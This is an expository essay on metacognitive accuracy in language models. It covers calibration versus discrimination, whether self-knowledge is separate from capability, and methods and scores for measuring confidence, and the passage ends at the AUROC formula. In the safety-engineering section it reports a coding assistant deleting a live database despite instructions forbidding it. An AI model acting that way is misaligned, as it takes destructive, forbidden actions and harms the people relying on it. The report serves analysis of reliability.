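# Metacognitive accuracy in AI models as a quality separate from capability

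## Knowing an answer and knowing whether you know it

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and more recently researchers have looked for something like it in large language models. The aspect that matters most to people who rely on a model's answers is metacognitive accuracy, which is how well the model's judgements about its chance of being right match its actual results. A model can do well on tests and still give no useful sign of which answers it got wrong. Some researchers conclude that self-knowledge is separate from capability and that developers should measure and report both. Others think it comes with capability, or doubt that existing tests measure self-knowledge at all.

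*Why language models hallucinate*, an OpenAI article on why models state falsehoods confidently, compares two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Although o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers, a person who acted on every answer they received would have been right about 24% of the time with o4-mini and about 46% of the time with gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both models are now old, but users of other models can face the same choice between an assistant that is right slightly more often and one that tells them when it is unsure. The less accurate model can be the better one to work with, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and what the person can do when the model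 declines.

The newer model may have picked out the questions it was going to get wrong and declined those, or it may have been able to answer a good deal more than 22% correctly and declined more or less at random. We can't tell which from OpenAI's three percentages, because nobody marked the answers the model would have given to the questions it declined.

### Capability, confidence, calibration and discrimination

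Capability is how often a model gets tasks right on ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A model that solves 80 of 100 algebra problems has a capability of 80% on that set.

Confidence is any number that represents the model's estimated chance of being right. The model may state it in words, as in "I'm 70% sure". Researchers can also get it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), or by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the same answer comes back.

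Metacognitive accuracy is how well confidence matches results, and it has two parts. Calibration is how closely the level of confidence matches the rate of success. For example, someone who reports 75% confidence on a run of questions is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Discrimination, which many papers call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 90% confidence to its right answers and 40% to its wrong ones discriminates very well.

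Either part can exist without the other. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, and its confidence is no help at all in deciding which answers to check. Now suppose a model reports 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could sort its answers without a single mistake. Real models fall in between. Steyvers and Peters show results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions: its confidence ran above its actual success rate, but a randomly chosen right answer still had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time. (Researchers call this last figure the AUROC; 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.)

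Poor calibration is also usually easier to repair than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that a correction applied after training can often fix calibration, for example by turning every stated 95% into 70%. Such a correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't improve discrimination, which typically requires changes to the model's design or training. The missing fact about gpt-5-thinking-mini concerns discrimination.

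### Monitoring and control

Psychologists distinguish the act of declining a question from the judgement behind it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, described the mind as working on two levels. On the object level, a person does a task, such as learning a list of words. On the meta-level, the person keeps a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, by which the person starts, continues or stops the task. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control provides no information about how the task is going, so it needs monitoring to guide it.

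Nelson and Narens had people study each item on a list for as long as they liked, until they were sure they would recall the whole list on a later test. On the test, participants recalled 49% of the items. They seem to have stopped studying early because they misjudged what they had learned, although Nelson and Narens also called for more research on the role of motivation.

In a language model, monitoring produces the confidence, and control is what the model does with it, such as abstaining, checking the answer with a search or a calculation, or asking the user for help. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper released by OpenAI, contains a small example of control failing. When asked for a named researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, an open-source model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Anyone who asked three times could have inferred low confidence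 from the disagreement, yet the model answered each time. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports a similar problem on a larger scale, with models often failing to adapt their behaviour to internal information that predicts whether they will succeed.

A model can also fail in the opposite way. If it is trained to decline often but monitors its own knowledge poorly, it will turn down many questions it would have answered correctly. A high abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

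### The same distinction in people

In people, the ability to judge one's own answers varies separately from the ability to answer. Fleming and colleagues (2010), in *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure*, showed 32 people pairs of brief displays and asked which of the two contained a patch of stronger contrast. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from one to six. The experimenters kept adjusting the contrast so that everybody was right about 71% of the time. Even so, discrimination, or how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, ranged from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.75. It was also fairly consistent between the two halves of each person's trials. The study found no significant correlation between discrimination and performance, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because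 the design had removed nearly all the differences in performance. The stronger evidence is the wide, stable variation in discrimination among people who were equally good at the task.

In *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011) gave the same people two unrelated visual tasks. Those who judged their own answers well on one task tended to do so on the other, even though being good at one task did not predict being good at the other.

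Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, concluded from a review of this literature that performing a task and judging one's own answers are separable abilities, but that people generally judge their answers better when they perform the task better. One would expect this if the judgement draws partly on the same evidence as the answer, because clearer evidence would then improve both. This relationship makes raw comparisons of metacognitive accuracy between a strong performer and a weak one hard to interpret, and the same difficulty arises with language models.

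### What a model could know about itself

The narrowest kind of self-knowledge is a judgement about one answer already given. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They let a model answer a question, then showed it its own answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability the model put on "true", which they labelled P(True), as the measure of its confidence.

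A model might also estimate whether it will succeed at a task before attempting it. This is most useful for long tasks, such as a programming job that would take hours. Kadavath and colleagues called their version of this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They had a model answer each question 30 times, then trained an additional output of the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of those answers was correct.

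A model can also make a broader judgement about a whole domain, for example that it is reliable on European history and poor on drug interactions. This judgement could be right even if the model could not identify any of its wrong answers on drug interactions. Finally, a model's knowledge of its own behaviour need not concern correctness. Steyvers and Peters describe experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than they predicted another model's, and others in which models could describe habits they had picked up in training even though the training data never described them.

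At least in people, accuracy at one kind of judgment about one's own knowledge is a poor guide to accuracy at the others. Nelson and Narens report that three kinds of prediction about one's own memory are not highly correlated: how easy something will be to learn, whether one will recall it later, and whether one knows something one can't currently recall. Fleming and Dolan describe patients with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex who had become worse at the last kind of prediction, though their confidence in answers they had already given was as accurate as before.

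Ordinary benchmarks don't measure whether a model knows when it is right. They score a model by counting the answers that match a key. They don't record how well the model expected to do beforehand or how sure it was afterwards, so a lucky guess counts as much as solid knowledge. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Some benchmarks record more than accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a separate grade for questions "not attempted", which captures abstention but not confidence. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Scale AI publishes a calibration error based on the confidence that models state, but it ranks the models by accuracy. In its figures for 1 May 2026, reproduced in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 46% of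 answers right and a calibration error of 51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro came second with 44% right and an error of 38%. Gemini therefore ranked higher even though its stated confidence was further from its actual success rate. Neither accuracy nor calibration error measures discrimination.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including metacognition, and propose comparing AI systems with a sample of human adults on each. They found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition. In an accompanying announcement with the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) opened a public competition to design better tests.

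### From early optimism to mixed findings

Researchers were asking people to rate their confidence long before computers existed. Fleming and Dolan trace the practice to Peirce and Jastrow, who had observers grade their certainty about a perceptual judgement from 0 to 3. For language models, an important early study is the 2022 work of Kadavath and colleagues, in which the largest model tested could partly predict its own correctness. Answers to which it gave a probability of being true, or P(True), above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general, and its judgement improved when it was first shown several of its other attempts at the same question. The model also estimated the probability that it knew an answer, or P(IK). After training on trivia alone, this estimate separated the trivia questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86. The estimate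 also rose when the model was given relevant information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18%, but at 78% when a Wikipedia article on the subject preceded the question.

The same trivia-trained estimate transferred unevenly to other tasks. It reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems, and its calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor. Models further trained on human preferences, as commercial chatbots are, looked badly miscalibrated, although one simple adjustment to their output probabilities largely fixed this. Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what the particular model knows. To check, they compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's estimate was on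 average only about six percentage points higher for the questions it alone got right than for those only the other got right.

They found that larger models were more accurate and, in almost all cases, better calibrated. But across the many tasks in one large benchmark collection, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

In later work, Liu and colleagues describe discrimination in current models as generally weak to moderate, with some studies finding that commercial models beat people on particular tasks and others finding persistent overconfidence. Steyvers and Peters attribute part of this disagreement to how studies measure confidence, since confidence read from a model's token probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence the model states in words.

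## The main views on whether self-knowledge is a separate quality

The mixed findings leave three positions open: self-knowledge may be separate from capability, it may come with capability, or the usual tests may not measure it at all. Someone who accepts that the two are separate may still think that accuracy and outside checks matter more in practice.

### Self-knowledge as a separate quality

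The simplest argument that self-knowledge is a separate quality is logical, since two models can be equally accurate but differ in how well they identify their own errors. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first reports 60% confidence in every answer, while the second reports 100% in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones. They get the same benchmark score, and both are perfectly calibrated. A person with time to check and correct 40 answers could use the second model's confidence reports to find all 40 errors and end up with 100 right answers. With the first model, the person would have to pick 40 answers at random, which would catch about 16 errors and bring the total to about 76.

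Psychologists call the first quantity Type-1 performance and the second Type-2 sensitivity, according to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how the choice of confidence scale affects language models.

The logical argument shows only that a benchmark score can't guarantee any particular level of discrimination. The two may still be correlated, as height and weight are, so only measurement can show how far they vary separately in real models.

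Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, apply the distinction to factual questions. A model can improve by learning more facts or by getting better at telling the facts it knows from those it doesn't. They argue that most progress so far has come from learning more facts, and they conjecture that the second kind of improvement is inherently difficult. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share falls to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

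Yona and colleagues propose a remedy that separates self-knowledge from capability more completely. They want a model's words to match its internal uncertainty, which they define by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. "I'm confident" would then mean "I would probably say the same next time". This standard concerns only the model's own state, so a model could meet it without knowing whether its answer is true, even if it gave the same wrong answer every time with full confidence. They call such cases honest mistakes and think that only more knowledge can fix them. Their proposal is therefore narrower than metacognitive accuracy, which depends on whether the answers are right.

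#### The argument from safety engineering

Engineers who build dangerous machinery want it to recognise when it is likely to fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and applied it to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions). They found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They note that systems in aviation and nuclear power often switch to a safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold.

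The engineering argument depends on having a fallback, such as a person who can take over the jobs a system flags. Suppose one system fails on 100 jobs in 1,000 and flags all of them beforehand, while another fails on only 20 but flags none. If a person can take over the flagged jobs, the first system causes no failures and the second still causes 20. If nobody can take over, the second system is better because it fails less often.

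Rabanser and colleagues call all four properties "independent of raw capability". They write that a highly capable system can be unreliable and that a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits. One of their examples of a capable system failing is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. This is good evidence that capability doesn't guarantee reliability, but weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because the assistant broke a rule and more accurate confidence might not have stopped it.

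The claim of independence also needs some care. For their overall measure of predictability, Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and this varies with accuracy. On their scale, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% would score 0.95. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% would score 0.76. Neither can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so the whole difference comes from capability. (They also report calibration and AUROC separately.)

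#### The argument from computation

OpenAI argues in its article on hallucination that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, and that avoiding hallucinations doesn't require the kind of intelligence that only larger models have. For example, a small model that has never learned Māori can decline to answer a question in that language, while one that has learned a little must estimate how likely it is to be right. If this is right, a weak model could have good self-knowledge, and developers would not have to wait for stronger models to achieve this.

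The accompanying OpenAI paper gives a mathematical reason for thinking that judging answers is easier than producing them. To produce a valid answer, a model must in effect decide, for each thing it might say, whether that would be valid. The proof makes this precise by turning a language model into a judge. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Apart from two correction terms, it follows that

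error rate when producing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

The correction terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated in a certain sense. Birthdays meet the first condition, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that meets the second and misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it produces them itself.

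But the judge in this proof has an easier task than a model assessing its own work, because it only has to reject random errors. The model has to catch mistakes that were plausible enough for it to produce.

Calibration takes little computation because it is an undemanding standard. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, one of the paper's four authors, said in an interview with the software company Arize that a model could output the same average probability for every document and still be calibrated, as with the model that reports 60% for everything. OpenAI's claim about computation therefore holds for calibration but doesn't extend to discrimination, the part of self-knowledge that Yona and colleagues expect to be hard. The Māori example has a similar limit. Total ignorance of a subject is easy to recognise, but people mostly ask models about subjects on which the models have some knowledge,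 and the example itself suggests that self-knowledge takes more work in those cases.

#### The argument from psychology

Metacognition has its own place among the ten faculties into which Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence. Eight of the ten are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
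- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Within metacognition, Burnell and colleagues distinguish knowledge of one's own abilities and habits, control, and monitoring, which includes estimating one's chance of being right and noticing errors.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing each AI system with human adults, which would give it a profile across the ten. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 30% at metacognition, and a single overall score would hide the difference. In this scheme, metacognition is itself a capability, in a broader sense than success on ordinary benchmarks. They also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect a general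 tendency toward caution rather than self-knowledge.

Burnell and colleagues' list of cognitive faculties is a reason to test metacognition separately, but it doesn't show that the results will differ from those for other faculties. The list is based on research about people, and they accept that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to AI. They also expect the faculties to overlap and build on one another.

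Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. They say people need metacognition to choose between sensible rules that conflict, to see what information they lack, and to notice when a usually reliable method has produced nonsense. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist has to choose between "trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more", and consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, a test of how models revise their beliefs, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) likewise describe recognising fragile reasoning as a qualitatively different competence from getting answers right.

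One might reply that a cardiologist who knows when to ask for help is simply a better cardiologist. A cardiology exam wouldn't measure the difference, but that could be a fault in the exam.

### Self-knowledge as part of capability

One view is that self-knowledge comes with capability. No well-known researcher on the question advocates this view, so it is best treated as an objection to separating the two. The argument is that judging an answer draws on the same knowledge as producing it. Someone who knows a lot of chemistry will answer more chemistry questions correctly and will also spot more wrong answers, including their own. More capable models should therefore be better at both answering questions and judging their answers.

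Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, gives this argument a precise form. Suppose a model must decide whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. In the theory, each sentence produces a single internal value, which tends to be above zero for positive sentences and below zero for negative ones but varies randomly from one sentence to the next. The model answers "positive" if the value is above zero and "negative" if it is below, and its confidence depends on how far the value is from zero. The distance between the average values for the two kinds of sentence, in standard deviations, is called d′ and represents the model's skill at the task.

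The same value supplies both the answer and the confidence. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative sentences and the noise is normally distributed, a model with a d′ of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and its AUROC is about 0.66 if its confidence makes full use of the internal value. Under the same conditions, a model with a d′ of 2 is right about 84% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Both models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as their evidence allows, so the gap in AUROC comes entirely from the gap in skill.

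Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, use this theory to warn that a difference in discrimination between two models may be only a by-product of a difference in skill. They conclude that researchers should take skill into account before comparing models' self-knowledge, not that self-knowledge and capability are the same thing.

The theory sets an upper limit on discrimination but no lower limit, so greater skill makes better self-knowledge possible but doesn't guarantee it. A skilled model can fail to use the information it has, for instance by always reporting 95% confidence regardless of its internal value. A model can also exceed the upper limit by gathering more evidence after it answers.

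The inequality in the OpenAI paper gives the objection some further support. If a model's error rate in producing statements is at least about twice its error rate in judging them, then a calibrated model that rarely produces errors must be good at telling valid statements from random errors. But a model that judges statements well might still be poor at producing answers. This would explain why self-knowledge tends to rise with capability even if the two are distinct.

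Burnell and colleagues list metacognition separately, but they acknowledge that a system's knowledge of its own abilities may be just a special case of its knowledge of the world. For example, a model's unreliability on drug interactions is a fact like any other. That fact is hard for the model to learn, though, because people wrote most of its training text before the model existed.

Yona and colleagues consider a related objection to their position, that training may lead models to represent internally which statements are true. If so, models already have the self-knowledge, and researchers only need better ways to read it out. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation covers the full range of rare facts, and they think models' existing signals of uncertainty offer more immediate room for improvement.

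The biggest problem with the objection is that a model that uses the same knowledge to answer and to check will tend to miss its own mistakes. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and, if asked to check the answer, will probably approve it. Teaching it that the capital is Canberra corrects this answer but doesn't help it detect the other things it has learned wrongly. As a model improves, the errors it could easily catch may disappear first, leaving those it is worst at recognising. Liu and colleagues also describe research in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made their self-assessments less accurate. This would be surprising if self-knowledge simply followed from being better at the task.

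### Doubts about what the tests measure

A model may also score well on a test of self-knowledge just by recognising which questions are hard. Suppose a test has 100 simple sums, of which a model gets 95 right, and 100 questions about the birthdays of minor historical figures, of which it gets 20 right. If the model reports 95% confidence for every sum and 20% for every birthday, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is about 0.88, counting ties as half. Yet within each group, its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who had seen its results on a few similar questions could have made the same predictions.

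Kadavath and colleagues worried in 2022 that their model's estimates might partly reflect how hard a question is for any model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes outside predictors that learn from records of past results to estimate whether a named model will answer a given question correctly. If such a predictor can predict a model's success as well as the model can, the model's own prediction is no evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

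Confidence can also follow cues that have little to do with success. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Rhodes and Castel showed people words in large and small type. People were more confident that they would remember the words in large type, but this confidence bore no meaningful relation to what they later remembered. In language models, the equivalent cues might be the wording of a prompt or patterns specific to one benchmark. The paper also warns that an easy task can make metacognition look good by accident. A model that always reports high confidence will appear well calibrated on any test where it is nearly always right.

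Some of what looks like self-knowledge may be a trained style of speech. Developers can train a model to express doubt by using example answers, but the right amount of doubt depends on what that particular model can answer correctly. If a fixed set of examples pairs a question with "I don't know", a model that can answer the question learns to express unwarranted doubt. Yona and colleagues warn that models may learn simple rules this way, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of their internal state.

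*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) raises the doubt about style most directly. Six models had to identify a teenager's writing and state their confidence. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and hardly varied between items, while other models had much lower averages. A confidence figure was a far better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was correct. However, guessing a writer's age is an unusual task, and a model with no useful evidence about a text would have no basis for varying its confidence.

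These doubts may set too high a standard. Johnson and colleagues discuss one theory on which people don't observe their own reasoning either, but infer it, often wrongly, from what they have said and done. If that is right, a model that infers its chances of being correct from the type of question is doing something similar. The inference can also be useful, since a warning about birthdays helps a person decide which answers to check, however the model arrived at it.

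The source of the signal matters more when the questions are all about equally hard, because difficulty then doesn't help sort the answers. It also matters when choosing between two models for the same question. If both models report only how hard the question is, their reports will be the same even if only one can answer it.

### Accuracy and outside checks

A more practical objection is that self-knowledge is real and separate but should have a low priority. This position has no well-known advocate either, though parts of it appear in the work of people who disagree with it. Suppose a model writes 100 pieces of code, 90 of them correct, and automatic tests catch eight of the ten faulty ones. Two faulty pieces remain undetected, however badly the model judges itself. A model that got 98 right would also leave two, even without tests. On this view, developers should focus on making models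 more accurate and checks more thorough.

An outside check also may not share the model's mistakes, whereas the model's own confidence draws on much the same knowledge that led to the error. A test runs the code and compares the result with what the programmer wanted. A second model may have learned different facts, and a human reviewer may know something that neither model does.

Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it. This makes it harder to separate self-knowledge from outside checks. An agent that runs tests before reporting that it has finished will have more information about its own success than the same model without the tests. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating the whole system has an odd side, and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when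 handed a calculator.

Yona and colleagues dispute the objection that access to search makes self-knowledge unnecessary. A model with search still has to decide when to use it, and what to believe when a result contradicts what it has learned. A model that can't judge its own uncertainty will search for things it already knows, or fail to search when it should. Good results may then reflect the quality of the search engine, and the weakness will show only when the search fails. The OpenAI paper adds that search may not help with some errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

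Outside checks also take time and money, and self-knowledge can help direct them. Servajean and Servajean give the example of people checking only the outputs that an AI system has reported as unreliable. If the system is good at telling its correct outputs from its errors, a reviewer who has time to read a tenth of the output will find most of the errors, compared with about a tenth of them if the system cannot tell the difference. The case for putting outside checks first is therefore most convincing where checks are quick, cheap and thorough, as with code that has a good set of tests, and least convincing where checking an answer takes as long as producing it.

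### Five questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Do scores for self-knowledge and capability come apart in real models? If the objection from shared knowledge is right, the more accurate models should usually be the better judges of themselves. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a comparison of 20 models, reports roughly the reverse order, though such rankings depend heavily on how researchers allow for differences in skill.

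2. Does the result hold for long tasks? Most of the arguments above concern short questions with one right answer. An agent that will work for hours has to estimate its chances before it starts, when it has not yet seen most of the difficulties.

3. Is the signal about the model itself? A model with real self-knowledge should predict its own successes better than an outsider who sees the same questions, particularly where its strengths differ from those of other models.

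4. Does better self-knowledge make a model a better partner? The answer depends on what a mistake costs and what happens to the tasks a model declines. It also depends on whether people pay attention to a model's confidence, since a warning that everyone ignores is worth nothing.

5. Will better training remove the problem? OpenAI blames the persistence of confident errors largely on grading that rewards guessing, which developers could change. Yona and colleagues suspect a deeper limit on how well models can separate what they know from what they don't. If OpenAI is right, today's differences in self-knowledge may turn out to be temporary.

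## How self-knowledge is measured apart from accuracy

Measuring self-knowledge apart from accuracy requires a score that doesn't rise merely because a model gets more tasks right. To produce one, researchers choose tasks that the model sometimes fails, obtain a confidence figure for each answer, grade the answers, and calculate how well the confidence matched the grades. An error at any step can look like a property of the model.

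### Choosing the tasks

The tasks must produce both right and wrong answers, because confidence can't distinguish errors from right answers if the model makes no errors. They also can't be so hard that the right answers are luck. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a person who guesses at random between two options. Half the guesses are right, but the person has no evidence about which ones, so a score of zero for self-knowledge would reflect the task rather than the person.

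For experiments on people, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) recommends two-choice tasks on which participants are right more than about 69% of the time, with at least 100 trials per participant. Fewer trials give unreliable scores. When Rahnev scored people's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials separately, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.42 with blocks of 50 trials, compared with 0.86 with blocks of 100.

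Rahnev also advises keeping difficulty constant, since mixing easy and hard items inflates the scores, as in the earlier example of simple sums and obscure birthdays. But people ask models both easy and hard questions, so a mixed test may better predict how useful a model's confidence will be in practice, even though it measures self-knowledge less cleanly.

### Obtaining confidence

#### Token probabilities

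One source of confidence is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Longer answers multiply more probabilities together and would look less certain for that reason alone. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, therefore took an average over the L tokens of the answer:

confidence = (1/L) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token L)]

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Confidence based on these probabilities helps predict whether an answer is correct. Cacioli sorted the trivia answers of Gemma-2, a small Google model, into four equal groups by confidence. In the lowest group, 31% of the answers were right, compared with 86% in the highest.

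Cacioli nevertheless calls it a measure of fluency, because it also depends on how predictable the wording is. A model that can name the capital of Australia may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", so the probability of either wording understates its confidence in the answer. A common misconception may also be more predictable than an obscure truth. Liu and colleagues note that training on human preferences can change the probabilities too. Some companies don't release the probabilities.

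#### A stated number

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence, usually from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, but models use very little of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; first released as *Rescaling confidence*) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up more than 78% of its confidence ratings, and for one model they made up 92%. The most common values were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

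The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so higher numbers still tended to go with right answers. But if a model gives 95 to half its answers, nobody can use the number to decide which of those answers to check first.

Dai and Wang also varied the scale. When they asked for a number between 60 and 100, the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading across the new range, which suggests that the models write certain numbers partly out of habit. A scale from 0 to 20 appeared to give better results than the usual one, although the score used to compare them has a weakness discussed below.

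#### Agreement among repeated answers

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it a question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. Eight matches out of ten would mean 80% confidence. Some variants reword the question each time or add a misleading hint to see whether the answer changes. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, compared methods of this kind with stated confidence and found that the choice of method affected how good a model's metacognition appeared.

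Repeated sampling takes several times as much computation as generating a single answer, and it requires deciding whether answers such as "JFK" and "President Kennedy" are the same. Its greatest weakness is that it assigns 100% confidence to a wrong answer if the model gives that answer every time.

#### A probe on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers train it on graded answers to predict whether the model will be right. A probe may detect a signal that the model's words don't convey, but it requires access to the activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

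A probe can show that a model contains information about whether its answers are correct, but not that the model uses this information. Liu and colleagues describe a probe that led to better decisions about when to use tools, but the improvement depended on an outside system acting on the probe's output. The way probes are trained also makes their results harder to interpret. Because a probe learns from graded answers, it may learn which kinds of question the model tends to fail, and its predictions would then rely on information that wasn't in the model.

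#### A bet or a choice to delegate

In the last method, the model makes a decision instead of giving a number. It may stake points on its answer, or choose between answering and handing the question to someone else. Liu and colleagues describe games of this kind that draw on research on animals, which can't report their confidence in words. Other researchers have used bets to test agents on longer tasks.

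Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and passing scores nothing. A model that maximises its expected score will answer only if it thinks its chance of being right is above 75%. A pass therefore shows that its confidence was below 75%, but not whether it was 70% or 10%. The inference fails if the model has misread the rules or is cautious by habit.

Servajean and Servajean had three models classify sentences, for instance as positive or negative in tone, and sometimes told them that one of the two answers carried a high risk. All three models shifted their choices away from the risky answer. This is sensible, but it means that a model's choice reflects the stakes as well as its confidence.

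Bets may reveal more about people's self-knowledge than direct questions do. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* compared the two on a memory task for sounds and found that people's advance judgements made better use of the available evidence when expressed as bets. This may not hold for language models.

Each method has its own errors, so a comparison between two models is fair only if it uses the same method for both. Even then, the method may suit one model better than the other.

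### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but open answers are harder because a program that looks for an exact match will reject a correct answer inside a longer sentence. These errors make justified confidence look like overconfidence. If the program wrongly rejects one model's answers more often than another's, it can also create a false difference between them, as happened in the early versions of Cacioli's study.

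### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

The three most common scores can rank the same models differently. Cacioli gives the example of two imaginary models. Model A is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

For expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and calculate

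calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Model A has a single group, in which confidence and success rate are both 90%, so its error is 0. Model B has two groups. The answers given with 95% confidence make up 80% of the total and are all correct, which contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The answers given with 60% confidence make up the other 20% and are all wrong, which contributes 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. Model B's total error is therefore 0.16, so it looks much worse than Model A by this score.

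The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. Overconfidence and underconfidence within one group can cancel out. When a model gives its confidence in only a few round numbers, most groups contain hardly any answers.

The Brier score looks at answers one at a time, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.090. Model B scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074, so it now does slightly better.

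As Fleming and Lau explain, the Brier score combines three quantities. If p is the overall success rate,

Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration − resolution

- The term p(1 − p) depends only on accuracy and is largest when a model is right half the time.
- Calibration is the average squared gap between each level of confidence and the success rate at that level.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each level and the overall success rate p. It is high when different levels of confidence go with very different rates of success.

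AUROC ignores the level of confidence and looks only at the order. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = chance that the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × chance of a tie

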